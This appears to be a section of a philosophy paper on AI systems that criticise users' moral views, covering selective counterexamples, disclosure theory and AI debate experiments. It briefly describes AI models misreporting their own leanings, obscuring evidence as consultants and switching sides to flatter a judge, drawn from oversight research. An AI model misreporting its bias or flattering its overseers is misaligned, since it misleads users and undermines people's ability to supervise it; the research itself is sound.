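A listener who knows that a critic has taken a side can allow for it. In *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021) distinguish a literal listener, who takes the evidence at face value, from a more careful one, who considers what this particular speaker would have said if the facts were different. If a prosecutor would have made the same speech about an innocent defendant, the speech is no evidence of guilt.

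Suppose a test case picked at random goes badly for a wrong theory 60% of the time and for the right theory 20% of the time, which gives the ratio of 3 to 1. The right theory sometimes does badly because people's verdicts about cases are sometimes mistaken. Now suppose a critic reports two cases that go badly for A and doesn't mention B.

A listener who believes the critic tested both theories will treat its silence about B as evidence for B. If they assume B passed two tests of its own, their confidence in A falls to about 3%. Once they learn that the critic's job was to attack A, the silence is no longer evidence about B, and their confidence in A returns to 10%.

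They should probably go higher still. A critic told to attack A may have tried many cases and left out the ones where A did well. If it would report two failures whenever it could find two, the right level of confidence depends on how many cases it tried.

| Cases the critic tried on A | Confidence in A after hearing two failures |
|---|---|
| 2 | 10% |
| 5 | 22% |
| 10 | 38% |
| 20 | 48% |

A determined critic with 20 cases to choose from will find two failures 93% of the time even if A is correct. So the two failures are almost worthless as evidence, even though each is a genuine counterexample that the listener can check.

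When the listener knows that a critic is out to attack a theory, the criticism can make the theory more credible. Suppose the listener knows that the critic tried 20 cases and would have reported two failures if it could, but it reported only one. If theory A were wrong, the critic would almost certainly have found at least two, so the listener should become much more confident in A. Barnett and colleagues set out to explain this weak evidence effect, in which a weak argument for a conclusion makes people less inclined to believe it. They expect it only when the listener thinks that the speaker is trying to persuade and would have used a stronger argument if there were one.

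So the listener needs to know three things: which theory the critic examined, how hard it searched, and what it would have left out. Someone who talks to a chatbot usually knows none of these. The same two sentences about A could justify 10% confidence or 48%, and the person can't tell which, however carefully they check the counterexamples. If they thought it equally likely that the critic had tried two cases or 20, their confidence should be about 42%, because a critic that tries 20 cases is far more likely to find two failures. But they would need some reason to think those were the right possibilities.

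Everyone in a courtroom knows which side the prosecutor is on. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* describes generated court documents that show what this knowledge protects people against.

 

In one example from that 2025 paper, the prosecutor plays down evidence of innocence and dwells on partial fingerprints and a distant eyewitness. A judge reading such a document knows that a prosecutor wrote it and can ask what is missing. People questioned about ethics by a chatbot aren't told about its slant in this way. If the slant is a habit from training, the developer may not know about it either, and so couldn't disclose it.

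Suspicion without knowledge doesn't solve the problem, because people can discount criticism too much. Someone who wrongly assumes that a fair critic is trying to discredit A will stay near 48% when the evidence supports 10%. People also tend to find reasons to distrust a critic who attacks a view they like.

The claim that choosing flaws is already steering goes a little too far, because steering, as defined earlier, requires choices that the person doesn't see or hasn't agreed to. A critic who says "I was asked to find problems with A, I tried 20 cases, and these are the worst two" has been just as selective as one who doesn't explain the choice, but the listener can correct for it. When a critic doesn't disclose how the flaws were chosen, the claim seems right to me, even if nobody intended the slant.

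### Which belief gives way

Even if a critic presents an inconsistency fairly, logic alone doesn't determine which belief the person should give up, and the critic can influence that choice too.

Socrates, after whom Lara named SocrAI, often chose for people which of their conflicting beliefs to reject. In Plato's *Euthyphro*, a religious expert defines the pious as whatever pleases all the gods, then agrees to other ideas that contradict the definition. Socrates concludes that the definition is false and asks for a new one. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Socrates (469–399 BC)* (1998) calls this step "obviously wrong" as a matter of logic, since the mistake could lie in the other ideas, a possibility Socrates doesn't usually seem to consider. Potter's *The Elenchus and Ineradicable Truth* makes the same point about Socrates' method in general, since a contradiction derived from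 a set of premises proves only that they can't all be true.

Socrates does better in one passage of another dialogue, *Protagoras* (Plato, 1924). He points out that the claim that a thing has only one opposite conflicts with the claim that wisdom is different from temperance. He then asks Protagoras which claim they should reject, briefly leaving both options open. Socrates soon concludes that wisdom and temperance are the same, and doesn't return to the claim about opposites.

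Resolving an inconsistency the wrong way can leave a person worse off than the inconsistency did. Davidson observes in *Plato's Philosopher* that making our beliefs consistent "may as easily reduce as increase our store of knowledge". Suppose S is false and operating on the young man is wrong. A person who believes both S and the organ judgment has one true belief and one false one. If they keep S and give up the organ judgment, they are left with only the false belief.

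Even a small inconsistency can have several ways out. The person in the national service example can restore consistency, without dropping more than necessary, in four ways:

- deny that young people should be free to choose;
- deny that this freedom rules out national service;
- give up national service and deny that cutting crime would justify it;
- give up national service and deny that it cuts crime.

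List's two orders lead to only two of these. Neither leads the person to ask whether national service cuts crime, the only claim in the set they could look up.

There are more ways to change a principle than to drop it. Baumgaertner and Lassiter represent a principle as a typical case plus a limit on how far other cases may differ from it. When a new case falls just outside the limit but seems as if it should be inside, two equally small changes to the typical case can each let it in. Each change also lets in some cases that the other keeps out. Two people who both respond sensibly to the same counterexample can therefore disagree about the next case.

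With a few words, a critic can draw attention to one way of resolving a conflict by mentioning only that one. After the organ case, it might say, "So S needs to change," or ask, "So are you sure that operating is wrong?" Both remarks follow the same sound counterexample, but they point the person toward opposite outlooks. Neither is a recommendation in the ordinary sense, and someone reading the transcript later could easily miss the difference.

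The critic could instead say, "You can't hold both of these. Which are you surer of?" This leaves the choice with the person and encourages them to rank their beliefs by how sure they are of each, which protects against the effects of order. The question works less well if the critic has already shaped the ranking, because a person who has heard two flaws in A and none in B will say they are surer of B.

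## The view that an open adviser is safer than a pure critic

A person who has heard two flaws in A and none in B can allow for the imbalance if they know that the critic favours B. A critic can hide that preference, but an adviser has to state it. Suppose an adviser says, "I think it is always wrong to kill an innocent person, because otherwise the surgeon should operate." The listener can ask about the runaway trolley, ask for the best defence of saving the most lives, or talk to someone who disagrees. A critic with the same opinion might mention only the surgeon, which gives the listener no claim about killing to challenge. If the listener asks what it thinks, it can say that recommending views isn't its job.

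The argument from openness is that critics are as biased as advisers, and that people correct for a bias better when they know about it. Supporters can accept that advisers change more minds, because they think a large influence that people can see does less harm than a small one that nobody notices.

### Advice from the user's own values

*The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) proposes the main rival to the Socratic assistant, a design for people who fall short of their own standards. One example is someone who cares about the environment and has an empty cup to throw away, but doesn't know what the cup is made of or whether anyone recycles the contents of the nearest bin. The software would find out and name the right bin. It could also choose a restaurant for someone who cares about animal welfare, and rank the alternatives by how well each fits the user's values.

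Giubilini and Savulescu adapted the idea from the philosopher Roderick Firth, who explained moral statements by how an "ideal observer" would react to them. Firth's observer knows every non-moral fact, has no personal stake and is always consistent. It also gives everyone the same verdict, a feature Giubilini and Savulescu dropped. Their adviser gives conditional verdicts of the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this."

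A user can object to conditional advice by disputing the facts or by giving up the principle. Giubilini and Savulescu think that the adviser's answers will sometimes be counterintuitive, and that this might prompt a user to give up the principle. For example, a user who asks for utilitarian advice may hear that they should give away most of their income. They might decide to give more than they do now but less than advised, or conclude that utilitarianism demands too much and look for another theory. Lara and Deckers complained that nothing leads such a machine to question the user's values. On Giubilini and Savulescu's account, unwelcome advice can lead users to question their own values by serving as a counterexample to their principles.

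That depends on the advice being unwelcome. *道徳的AIエンハンスメントの擁護* (Takeshita, 2023), a Japanese defence of using AI for moral enhancement, considers a racist user who also has some beliefs that conflict with racism. The AI points out the inconsistency, and the user drops the beliefs that weren't racist, which makes the racism more coherent. The example is at least as much a problem for a critic, since pointing out the inconsistency causes the harm. Takeshita proposes that the AI say the racist beliefs are wrong. A critic could attack those beliefs harder than the others, but it couldn't explain why without declaring a view.

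Giubilini and Savulescu's design is also less open than its conditional form suggests. Many people can't state their principles, so the software would ask them questions and offer a range of ethical criteria to choose from. Whoever decides which criteria to offer makes the same sort of selection as a critic who decides which flaws to raise. A panel of moral experts would also set limits, such as a ban on advice about killing or stealing. Giubilini and Savulescu accept that killing is occasionally right, and want users to know that the adviser can't help with such cases. An adviser with this limit couldn't give advice on the surgeon or trolley cases.

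They also hope the adviser will lead users towards more objective moral codes and become "perhaps even [a] persuader". Its advice would then no longer follow from the user's values alone, and the user would need to know what values the system is adding.

### Carl Rogers on tape

Human professionals have tried for decades to help people without leading them. In the 1940s, the psychologist Carl Rogers developed non-directive therapy, in which the therapist gives no advice, tries to understand the client's feelings, and accepts the client whatever they say. Rogers knew that this was easier to claim than to do. In 1942 he noted that counsellors of every kind tended to think of themselves as "non-coercive and non-directive".

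Charles Truax, a psychologist who had worked with Rogers, tested whether Rogers's own acceptance of a client was unconditional. *Reinforcement and Nonreinforcement in Rogerian Psychotherapy* (1966) used recordings of one long, successful therapy that Rogers had conducted. Raters scored excerpts for nine kinds of client behaviour, including insight, anxiety, and how closely the client's way of speaking resembled Rogers's. They also scored the empathy, warmth and directiveness of Rogers's replies. If his acceptance had been unconditional, these scores should not have depended on the client's behaviour.

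They did depend on it for five of the nine kinds of behaviour. Truax then looked at which kinds changed during the therapy.

| Rogers's replies to the behaviour | Kinds that changed | Kinds that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Varied with it | 4 | 1 |
| Did not vary with it | 1 | 3 |

Truax read this as reinforcement, the process by which rewarded behaviour becomes more common. Rogers rewarded some kinds of talk with warmth, and the client talked in those ways more often.

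The evidence for that second step is thin. Truax studied one therapist, Rogers, with one client. If the nine kinds of behaviour were independent, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in six. A client who was recovering for other reasons would also show more insight. The changes were mostly in how the client talked, which is what people come to therapy to change. Rogers might have been just as warm whether the client decided to leave a marriage or to stay in it.

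The first step is better supported and is the one that matters for AI critics. A therapist famous for not leading people, who sincerely tried not to, still responded selectively. A chatbot could do the same even with a balanced list of flaws, if it said "good point" more often when the user doubted one principle than when they doubted the other.

Rogers's followers later moved away from the original ideal. In *La evolución histórica del paradigma de Carl Rogers*, Lietaer describes the main change in this school of therapy as a shift from a non-directive approach to one oriented towards the client's experience.

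### Genetic counselling

Genetic counsellors help people with decisions such as whether to test a pregnancy for an inherited disease. They adopted non-directiveness partly to distance themselves from eugenics, the movement to improve populations by controlling who has children. Wolff and Jung (1995), in *Nondirectiveness and Genetic Counseling*, suggest that the principle also came from Rogers, through social workers and psychologists who entered the field.

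Wolff and Jung cite a survey of medical geneticists in 19 countries, most of whom endorsed non-directiveness. All of them named helping people make their own decisions as a goal of counselling. But 97% also named preventing genetic disease, and 54% named reducing the number of carriers. A counsellor with those goals probably has an opinion about what a pregnant woman at high risk should do, but non-directiveness requires them to keep quiet about it.

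Angus Clarke, a British clinical geneticist, doubted that keeping quiet was enough. In *Is non-directive genetic counselling possible?* (1991), he argued that offering a prenatal test implies a recommendation to take it, and that this in turn implies a recommendation to end the pregnancy if the result is bad. A counsellor could choose every word carefully and still convey both messages by making the offer. Raising the organ case similarly suggests that the principle of saving the most lives is the one that needs attention.

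Michie and colleagues (1997), in *Nondirectiveness in Genetic Counseling*, analysed transcripts of 131 consultations. On average, each contained 5.8 pieces of advice, 5.8 evaluative statements, and 1.7 statements that selectively reinforced something the client did, thought or felt. None of the 11 counsellors described their style as "not at all" directive, and half of the clients who faced a decision felt the counsellor had steered them.

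Whether clients felt steered was a poor guide to how much advice and evaluation the transcript contained. How directive a consultation felt to the client had no association with how directive the raters judged it to be, and neither matched the counsellor's own description. Perhaps clients picked up on tone, or on gaps in what they heard, which a count of statements would miss.

Practitioners disagree about whether withholding information is directive. In *The Directiveness that Dare Not Speak Its Name*, Chańska and Grunt-Mejer (2022) gave 35 Polish geneticists a list of behaviours and asked which were directive. Answering a patient who asks "What would you do if you were in my position?" got 27 votes, and withholding some information from the patient got nearly as many, 25. The other ten geneticists did not mark withholding information as directive. A developer who agreed with those ten might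 forbid a chatbot to state an opinion but see no problem if it never mentioned the trolley.

Some counsellors have responded by stating their opinions openly. One of the 20 geneticists whom Eichinger, Elger and colleagues (2024) interviewed for *Attitudes Towards Non-directiveness Among Medical Geneticists in Germany and Switzerland* does so straight away. This geneticist said that most parents would infer an opinion even if there were none, and that a stated opinion can at least be put in context. If parents ask, another spends about five unpaid minutes sharing a likely personal choice and explaining that it comes from someone who has never been in their situation and may not be best for their family.

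Wolff and Jung also favour openness. They see counselling as a form of influence. They want counsellors to learn what influence they have, speak directly and keep checking how the client responds. They suspect that the term "non-directive" has survived partly because it protects the profession, since nobody can accuse a non-directive counsellor of pursuing bad goals. A developer could call its AI a "critic" to get the same protection.

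Clarke, however, a leading sceptic about non-directive counselling, ended up keeping a form of it. In *Ethics in genetic counselling*, Clarke and Wallgren-Pettersson (2018) reject the idea that counsellors should hand over information and step back, which they compare to abandoning the patient. They argue for an "active and engaged" form, in which the counsellor challenges patients with "what if" scenarios and raises factors they have avoided, but leaves the decision to them. This is close to the role of a good critic.

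### Teachers who say what they think

Educators have had a similar argument about whether teachers should share their own views on controversial questions with students. In *Discussing Controversial Issues* (1986), Thomas Kelly distinguished four positions. A teacher can keep such questions out of the classroom, promote one answer to them, lead a discussion while hiding their own opinion, or lead a fair discussion and say what they think. Kelly defended the last, which he called committed impartiality.

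Kelly's standard requires a teacher to give students a fair hearing of the competing views as well as state an opinion. An AI adviser that stated its opinion and then gave only the arguments for it would not be giving the other views a fair hearing.

Lawrence Stenhouse, who led the Humanities Curriculum Project in British schools from the late 1960s, was a well-known defender of the third position. He wanted the teacher to act as a neutral chair, because a teacher's authority gives their opinion more weight than its reasons deserve. *The Political Classroom* (2015), by Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy, treats disclosure as a matter of professional judgment that depends on the students and the purpose of the lesson. A chatbot talking to a stranger has much less information for making that judgment than a teacher who knows the class.

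### Deference to a stated view

Stenhouse's worry is more serious if people think an AI is wiser than they are. Suppose someone has no preference between theories A and B, and believes an AI is right about such questions nine times out of ten. If the AI says it favours B, they should become 90% confident in B without having checked anything. In the earlier example, it took two genuine flaws in A to move them that far, and they could check both flaws for themselves.

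Takeshita discusses a story by the philosopher Robert Sparrow about this kind of reliance. Adam's father is in a coma after a road accident. He could live another ten years in worse health with further treatment, but without it he would die and his organs would save three people. Adam follows the advice of an app that perfectly reproduces what experts in ethics would advise, and he sleeps well that night. Sparrow thinks Adam has been foolish, because the dilemma is Adam's own, its nature depends on his life and character, and he remains responsible for the decision whatever advice the app gives.

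Takeshita replies that people can treat an AI's opinion as one piece of evidence, or as a reason to start investigating. Even philosophers who object to taking moral beliefs on trust mostly object to doing so completely and permanently, and they allow exceptions, such as when a person's own judgment is badly biased. Takeshita also doubts that users would defer much. When about ten acquaintances tried Delphi, a 2021 system that labelled actions right or wrong, all of them began by looking for its mistakes. That was reasonable with Delphi, but it is weak evidence of how people treat today's far more capable models.

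Medical geneticists offer a more useful guide to when a recommendation is appropriate. Eichinger and colleagues support recommendations when a test could guide treatment, because the patient and doctor then largely want the same thing and the doctor knows more about how to get it. They think recommendations are generally wrong for reproductive decisions, which depend on a person's deepest values. Recommending a bin for the empty cup is closer to the treatment case, while choosing between saving the most lives and never killing an innocent person looks more like a reproductive decision.

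Withholding an opinion doesn't always prevent deference, though. Parents read opinions into their counsellor, and users who respect a critic may likewise defer to the opinion they think it holds. They then have the disadvantages of deference without being sure that the critic holds that opinion.

### Declarations that mislead

Openness helps only if the declared view is the one that guides the adviser's criticism. A human adviser can lie about that view, but an AI can misreport it without lying, because it learned to describe its leaning in training and that description may not match how it chooses counterexamples. For example, a model may attack one principle more often because the philosophers it was trained on did, yet still write that it has no preference.

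Such a statement is worse than none, because a listener who believes it will take the critic's silence about the rival principle as evidence for it.

An adviser can also truthfully say "I favour B" and leave out what the listener most needs to know, which is how many cases it tried before finding the ones that went badly for A. Without that number, the listener knows which way to correct for the adviser's preference but not how far.

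People may not correct enough even when they know about a bias. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were too high. Disclosing this made those advisers exaggerate more, and the estimators did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. An AI earns no fee and may not exaggerate in response to a disclosure. People would still discount its advice too little, and this may be worse in ethics, where nobody can check the answer afterwards as they could by counting coins.

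### How far people move and what they can see

Suppose ten people believe in always saving the most lives. A critic raises only the organ case, and two of them give up the principle without knowing that the critic left out the trolley case. An adviser tells another ten that the principle is false and describes the organ case, but also admits that the trolley case is a problem for the rule against killing. Six of these ten give up the principle.

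The adviser did three times as much wrong as the critic if the wrong lies in how far an AI moves people from the views they would have reached alone. But if the wrong is moving people in ways they can't see, the adviser did none, and the critic wronged at least the two people who changed their minds. It arguably wronged all ten, since the other eight also mistook a partial list for a fair one.

Both sides can appeal to autonomy. Berber describes autonomy as including freedom from manipulation, which favours the open adviser. Berber also describes it as relying on others only to the extent that a person still directs themselves, which favours the critic if people defer to advice.

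Neither distance nor visibility works well as the only standard. A standard based only on how far people's views move implies that a teacher who talks a class out of racism does more wrong than one who tries and fails. An AI that openly persuaded a whole country to adopt a false principle would have done nothing wrong if all that mattered was whether people could see the influence. Experiments that compare covert with open persuasion can measure how far each moves people, but not whether moving people further is worse than hiding the influence. Someone choosing an assistant for themselves has most reason to care about visibility, because it lets them correct for a bias. A developer with millions of users also has to care about distance, because a mistake that every user could have spotted will still spread if most don't look.

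## The view that critics should be set against each other

If nobody can build a neutral critic, and people correct too little for a bias even when the AI declares it, a developer could accept the bias and add a second AI with the opposite one. Suppose one AI raises only the organ case against S, the principle of saving the most lives. An AI that favours S would probably bring up the trolley case, which is a problem for K, the principle against killing an innocent person. The user then hears about both flaws without guessing what either AI left out.

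Gabriels and Volkman reach a similar design by criticising Lara's neutral assistant. They point out that the real Socrates had opinions and was "a philosopher, not a neutral librarian". They would build a virtual Epictetus, a virtual Confucius and other AI mentors, each trained on one tradition, and have them argue with the user and with one another. They base this on science, where researchers favour their own hypotheses and rely on colleagues who favour different ones to expose the bias. One tradition could have several competing mentors, and developers could add mentors one at a time.

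Gabriels and Volkman expect the objection that a bewildering set of voices would make moral improvement harder. They agree that it would, but say that making things harder is the philosopher's job, because people become skilled by struggling with questions. That is a good answer for a student with a term to spend on ethics, but someone who has to decide tonight whether to turn off a parent's life support may stop after the first mentor and so hear only one critic.

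They judge success by how clearly and sensitively the user takes part in moral discussion, so they don't try to show that rival mentors would reveal every serious flaw. Economists have studied a closely related question since the 1980s, mostly about buyers and sellers.

### When silence is bad news

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) modelled a salesperson who knows several facts about a product. The salesperson can hold facts back but can't lie, perhaps because the buyer can check or because the law punishes false advertising. If the buyer can tell when something is missing and assumes the worst about it, the salesperson ends up disclosing everything that matters. Milgrom credited the economist Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument.

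The reasoning works for criticism too. Suppose an AI that favours S has looked for counterexamples to S, and the listener thinks it is equally likely to have found none, one, two or three. The AI can report the true number or say nothing, and it tries to make the listener think the number is low.

1. With no information, the listener would guess 1.5, the average. An AI that found none will say so.
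2. Silence therefore means one, two or three, which average 2. An AI that found one does better by reporting it.
3. Silence now means two or three, which average 2.5, so an AI that found two also reports it.
4. Only an AI that found three has nothing to gain by speaking, and a listener who hears nothing concludes that there are three.

The listener learns the number every time, even from a biased source with no rival, but only if they know that the AI looked. Suppose there is an even chance that it never looked, and that it has no way to prove this. Its silence could then mean only that it hadn't looked. An AI that found two or three counterexamples will keep quiet, and the best guess of a listener who reasons perfectly will be about 1.8. People who use chatbots usually don't know whether the AI looked, and many would draw no conclusion from its silence and keep their original guess of 1.5.

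If a second AI has found the same counterexamples and wants S to look bad, one of the two always gains by reporting the number. The AI that favours S gains if there are none or one, and its rival gains if there are two or three. So even a listener who never considers why an AI might stay silent hears the truth.

Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, worked out when competition helps in this way. A sophisticated and well-informed listener may not need it. For a naive or ill-informed listener, competition isn't generally enough, although speakers with sufficiently opposed interests can make up for some of the listener's lack of sophistication or information. The central condition in Gentzkow and Kamenica's *Competition in Persuasion* (2011) is that some speaker must want the truth known, whatever it is.

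### How well moral criticism fits the models

| Assumption | Does it hold for moral criticism? |
|---|---|
| The listener can verify each claim | Mostly, for a single counterexample; hardly ever, for "there are no other serious flaws" |
| The listener knows what each speaker wants | Yes, if the developer assigns the sides and tells the user; no, for leanings picked up in training |
| Some speaker gains from each disclosure | Not for flaws that the rival views share |
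| The listener can take in everything | Rarely |

The third assumption fails even in the running example. A terminally ill patient in great pain asks a doctor to end their life, and the doctor does. Many people think this can be permissible. K forbids it, and S seems to forbid it too, since it saves nobody and treatment would prolong the patient's life. The case is therefore a counterexample to both principles for anyone who thinks the doctor acted permissibly. Neither an AI arguing for S nor one arguing for K has a reason to raise it, because it damages both sides about equally. A third critic who favoured neither principle would raise it, which is a reason to prefer Gabriels and Volkman's many mentors to a pair.

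Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the facts, in which case the salesperson reports the most favourable ones. If a listener has time for only two counterexamples, two opposed critics will presumably present the most damaging one against each principle, which is much better than hearing the two most damaging against S. Opposed critics also make it easier to discount for how hard a critic searched for flaws, because equal searches roughly cancel out, though the listener still has to know that the searches were about equal.

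Competition can even reduce what people learn. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's example, two firms each sell a drug that has a 20% chance of working well for any given customer. Half the customers buy whichever drug looks better. The other half buy only if the better drug is more likely than not to work well for them. Each firm decides whether to let customers find out whether its drug would work well for them.

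| | Firm B says nothing | Firm B reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A says nothing | Each sells to 25% of customers | A sells to 40%, B to 20% |
| Firm A reveals | A sells to 20%, B to 40% | Each sells to 34% |

Each firm sells more by saying nothing about its own drug, whatever the other firm does. So customers learn nothing, even though both firms would sell more if both revealed the facts about their drugs. The problem disappears if each firm can also publish facts about its rival's drug, because each then wants to do so. Mentors that only present their own traditions are like firms that can only report on their own drugs. If this parallel holds, a virtual Confucius should be free to criticize the Stoics as well as explain Confucianism.

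Taking turns can also keep speakers quiet. Gentzkow and Kamenica note that a speaker may withhold a helpful fact if disclosing it would lead others to reveal something worse. For example, an AI defending S might avoid the trolley case because the obvious reply is the surgeon case.

The effect of adding a second speaker also depends on whether disclosing or hiding evidence is costly. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) studies speakers who may or may not have evidence of their own. If disclosing evidence costs nothing, a second speaker doesn't change how much the first discloses, and the listener gains only what the second speaker adds. If disclosing is costly, the second speaker can make the first more secretive, because the first expects the other's evidence to correct some of the listener's suspicions anyway. The listener can then be worse off with two speakers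 than with one, even when the speakers want opposite things. If hiding evidence is costly instead, the effect reverses, and each speaker's openness encourages the other's.

A developer sets many of these penalties for AI critics during training. Penalising long answers discourages disclosure, while penalising the omission of a known flaw discourages hiding it. If models respond to such penalties as the speakers in the theory do, a developer who wants rival critics to keep each other honest should penalise omissions before adding a rival.

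### Debate and consultancy

Researchers have tested opposed AIs on people, though for a different purpose. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. Two equally capable AIs argue for opposite answers to a question, and a person or a weaker AI decides which answer is right. The proposal rests on the hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly.

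Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an assigned answer and the judge can ask it questions. The assigned answer is wrong about half the time. A critic that attacks only S is rather like a consultant that argues for K without saying so.

The early results depended heavily on what the judge could see. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates didn't help people answer hard questions about a text. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues reported that when debaters had a text that judges couldn't read, the judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the errors people made with consultants happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence, which a selective critic can also do.

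In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues used the same kind of hidden text and found that debates between stronger AI models helped weaker judges, and that more persuasive debaters helped them further. With consultancy, however, *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes how Khan's judges became less accurate as the consultants got stronger, because they agreed with them more often. If that carries over to ethics, one-sided critics will become more dangerous as AI improves, while critics set against each other may become more useful.

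Zachary Kenton and colleagues, also in 2024, had weak AI models judge stronger ones. Debate again beat consultancy. But when the debaters had no text hidden from the judge, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Moral questions are closer to this case, because the person already knows the details of the surgeon and trolley cases and their own beliefs. The AI's main advantage is that it knows more counterexamples.

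### Contested facts

Two later experiments tested people who already had opinions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, before and after questioning either two opposed AIs or one consultant. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used unfamiliar topics in science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft, and arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false general belief about the topic.

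| Experiment | Format | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate helped in both experiments, and consultancy didn't. The improvement in the 2026 experiment looks larger partly because the debate group started well below chance, and its final score is not far above chance.

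Judges in the COVID-19 experiment also switched answers less often in debates, doing so in about a quarter of sessions, compared with more than a third of consultancy sessions. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 9% of debates and 23% of consultancy sessions.

These results count against relying on openness alone. The consultants argued openly for their answers and took questions, as a good adviser would. But when a consultant argued for a wrong answer to someone who had started with the right one, that person ended up wrong about half the time.

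The comparison is unfair to advisers because a real adviser wouldn't argue for a false answer half the time. Rahman and colleagues found that judges finished with the right answer in about 84% of sessions when the consultant was right and about 37% when it was wrong, compared with 70% for debate. If people reacted the same way to any single adviser, one that was right more than about 70% of the time would lead them to the right answer more often than debate.

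*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) deals with the unfairness by not forcing the consultant to defend false answers. The critic checks a stronger model's proposed answer, so it is more of a verifier than an advocate, but it still helped weak AI judges. For facts about COVID-19, a developer can choose an adviser by measuring how often it is right. Nobody can do that for S and K, so the case for debate is stronger in ethics, although the evidence for it is weakest there.

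AI judges benefited less reliably from debate than people did. In the 2026 experiment, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. A developer could save users time by having an AI judge the debate and report the winner, but this would lose some of the benefit and leave users trusting one AI again.

### Debates about moral questions

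All of these experiments measured success against known answers, which ethics lacks. An AI can also defend S without telling a lie that its opponent could expose, so the better arguer may win even when both sides are honest.

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), Carro, Mester and colleagues ran debates on questions without known answers. They began with 300 moral dilemmas and contested questions of opinion, asked four AI models for their views, and kept the 145 on which no model changed its answer when the wording changed. The models then debated each other in pairs, with a weaker AI as the judge.

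When the researchers described the judge as disagreeing with the model, the model often chose to defend the judge's view instead of its own. Two AIs that were free to choose sides might therefore both flatter the user instead of opposing each other. Assigning sides avoids this, but the models were more persuasive when they argued for what they had said they believed. Suppose a developer assigns one copy of a model to defend S and another to defend K, and training has left the model inclined towards K. The copy defending K will probably argue better. The bias that the second critic was supposed to cancel would then reappear as a difference in how well the two copies argue, and a user who saw K win a debate that looked fair would have less reason to suspect bias.

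When the debaters took turns, the one who spoke second in each round usually had an advantage. Letting both write at the same time removes that extra chance to reply. But the person still has to read one of them first, and in List's model, reading order alone can decide the answer.

The judge usually gave the same verdict on a question no matter who was arguing, about 85% of the time in debates and 78% in consultancy. This suggests that neither format easily sways a judge, but the only questions left were ones on which every model had a stable view, so many may have been easy. Someone who is torn between S and K is probably easier to move. The judge was also an AI, and people may react differently.

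When the right answers aren't known, researchers can still check whether a debate brings out flaws on both sides, and whether people who start with the same beliefs reach the same conclusions more often than they do with single critics. Researchers testing a single model for balance need similar substitutes for accuracy.

### Shared blind spots

Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee disagreement. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) set GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash against each other in pairs on 1,000 everyday dilemmas from an internet forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. GPT-4.1 initially cleared the writer in roughly 80% of cases and the other two in a little over half, but most of the debates still ended in the first round because both models gave the same verdict. In those cases the user would hear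 no opposing view unless someone told one of the models to supply it.

An AI critic assigned to oppose another can't raise a flaw that both miss. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made on 568 forecasting questions. On a scale from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for perfectly matched ones, pairs of models averaged 0.77, while pairs of human forecasters typically score between 0.1 and 0.3. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they are accurate or come from the same developer. Using more accurate models may therefore not solve the problem.

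Suppose each of two critics has a 20% chance of missing a particular flaw in K. If their misses are unrelated, both miss it 4% of the time. If their misses have a correlation of 0.2, about the same as human forecasters' errors, both miss it 7% of the time. With a correlation of 0.77, both miss it 16% of the time, so the second critic adds very little. Forecasting errors are only a rough guide to how often models overlook the same counterexample, which nobody seems to have measured directly.

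The 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues gives some evidence that variety helps. Panels of seven AI judges read a debate and then discussed it. When all seven were copies of one model, discussion lowered their accuracy from 51% to 48%, though this could be chance. When the researchers drew the judges from five models and gave them different personas, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. Judges in a minority were more likely to give up a right answer than a wrong one in the panels of copies, but less likely to in the varied panels.

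Using a variety of models won't help if philosophers have published many more objections to S than to K, because every model inherits that imbalance. A developer could partly correct for this by giving the critic of K more time to search for new counterexamples. But the developer would have to decide how much extra time is fair, which requires an opinion about how flawed K is.

### Choosing the two sides

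Someone also has to decide which outlooks the debate includes. The running example has three consistent outlooks, and a debate between S and K leaves out the one that keeps both case judgments and neither principle. Each debater will attack the other's principle, and a person persuaded by both attacks may still feel obliged to pick a winner.

Asking about a single case doesn't avoid the problem, because the choice of case determines which outlook looks like the odd one out. Of the three outlooks, only the one built on S permits the surgeon to operate, and only the one built on K forbids the bystander to turn the trolley.

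Whoever picks the sides can also pick a weak opponent. K looks sensible next to "kill whenever it is convenient", even in an entirely honest debate. Adding more mentors makes a bad pairing less likely, but someone must still decide how many should represent each view. If four members of a panel of five would forbid the operation, S looks eccentric even if every member argues well. Gabriels and Volkman describe the user as the editor of the whole conversation, which offers some protection, but users can call only on mentors that somebody has built. They could also name the rival view themselves, if they know it exists.

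## Whether counterexamples and their order change people's moral views

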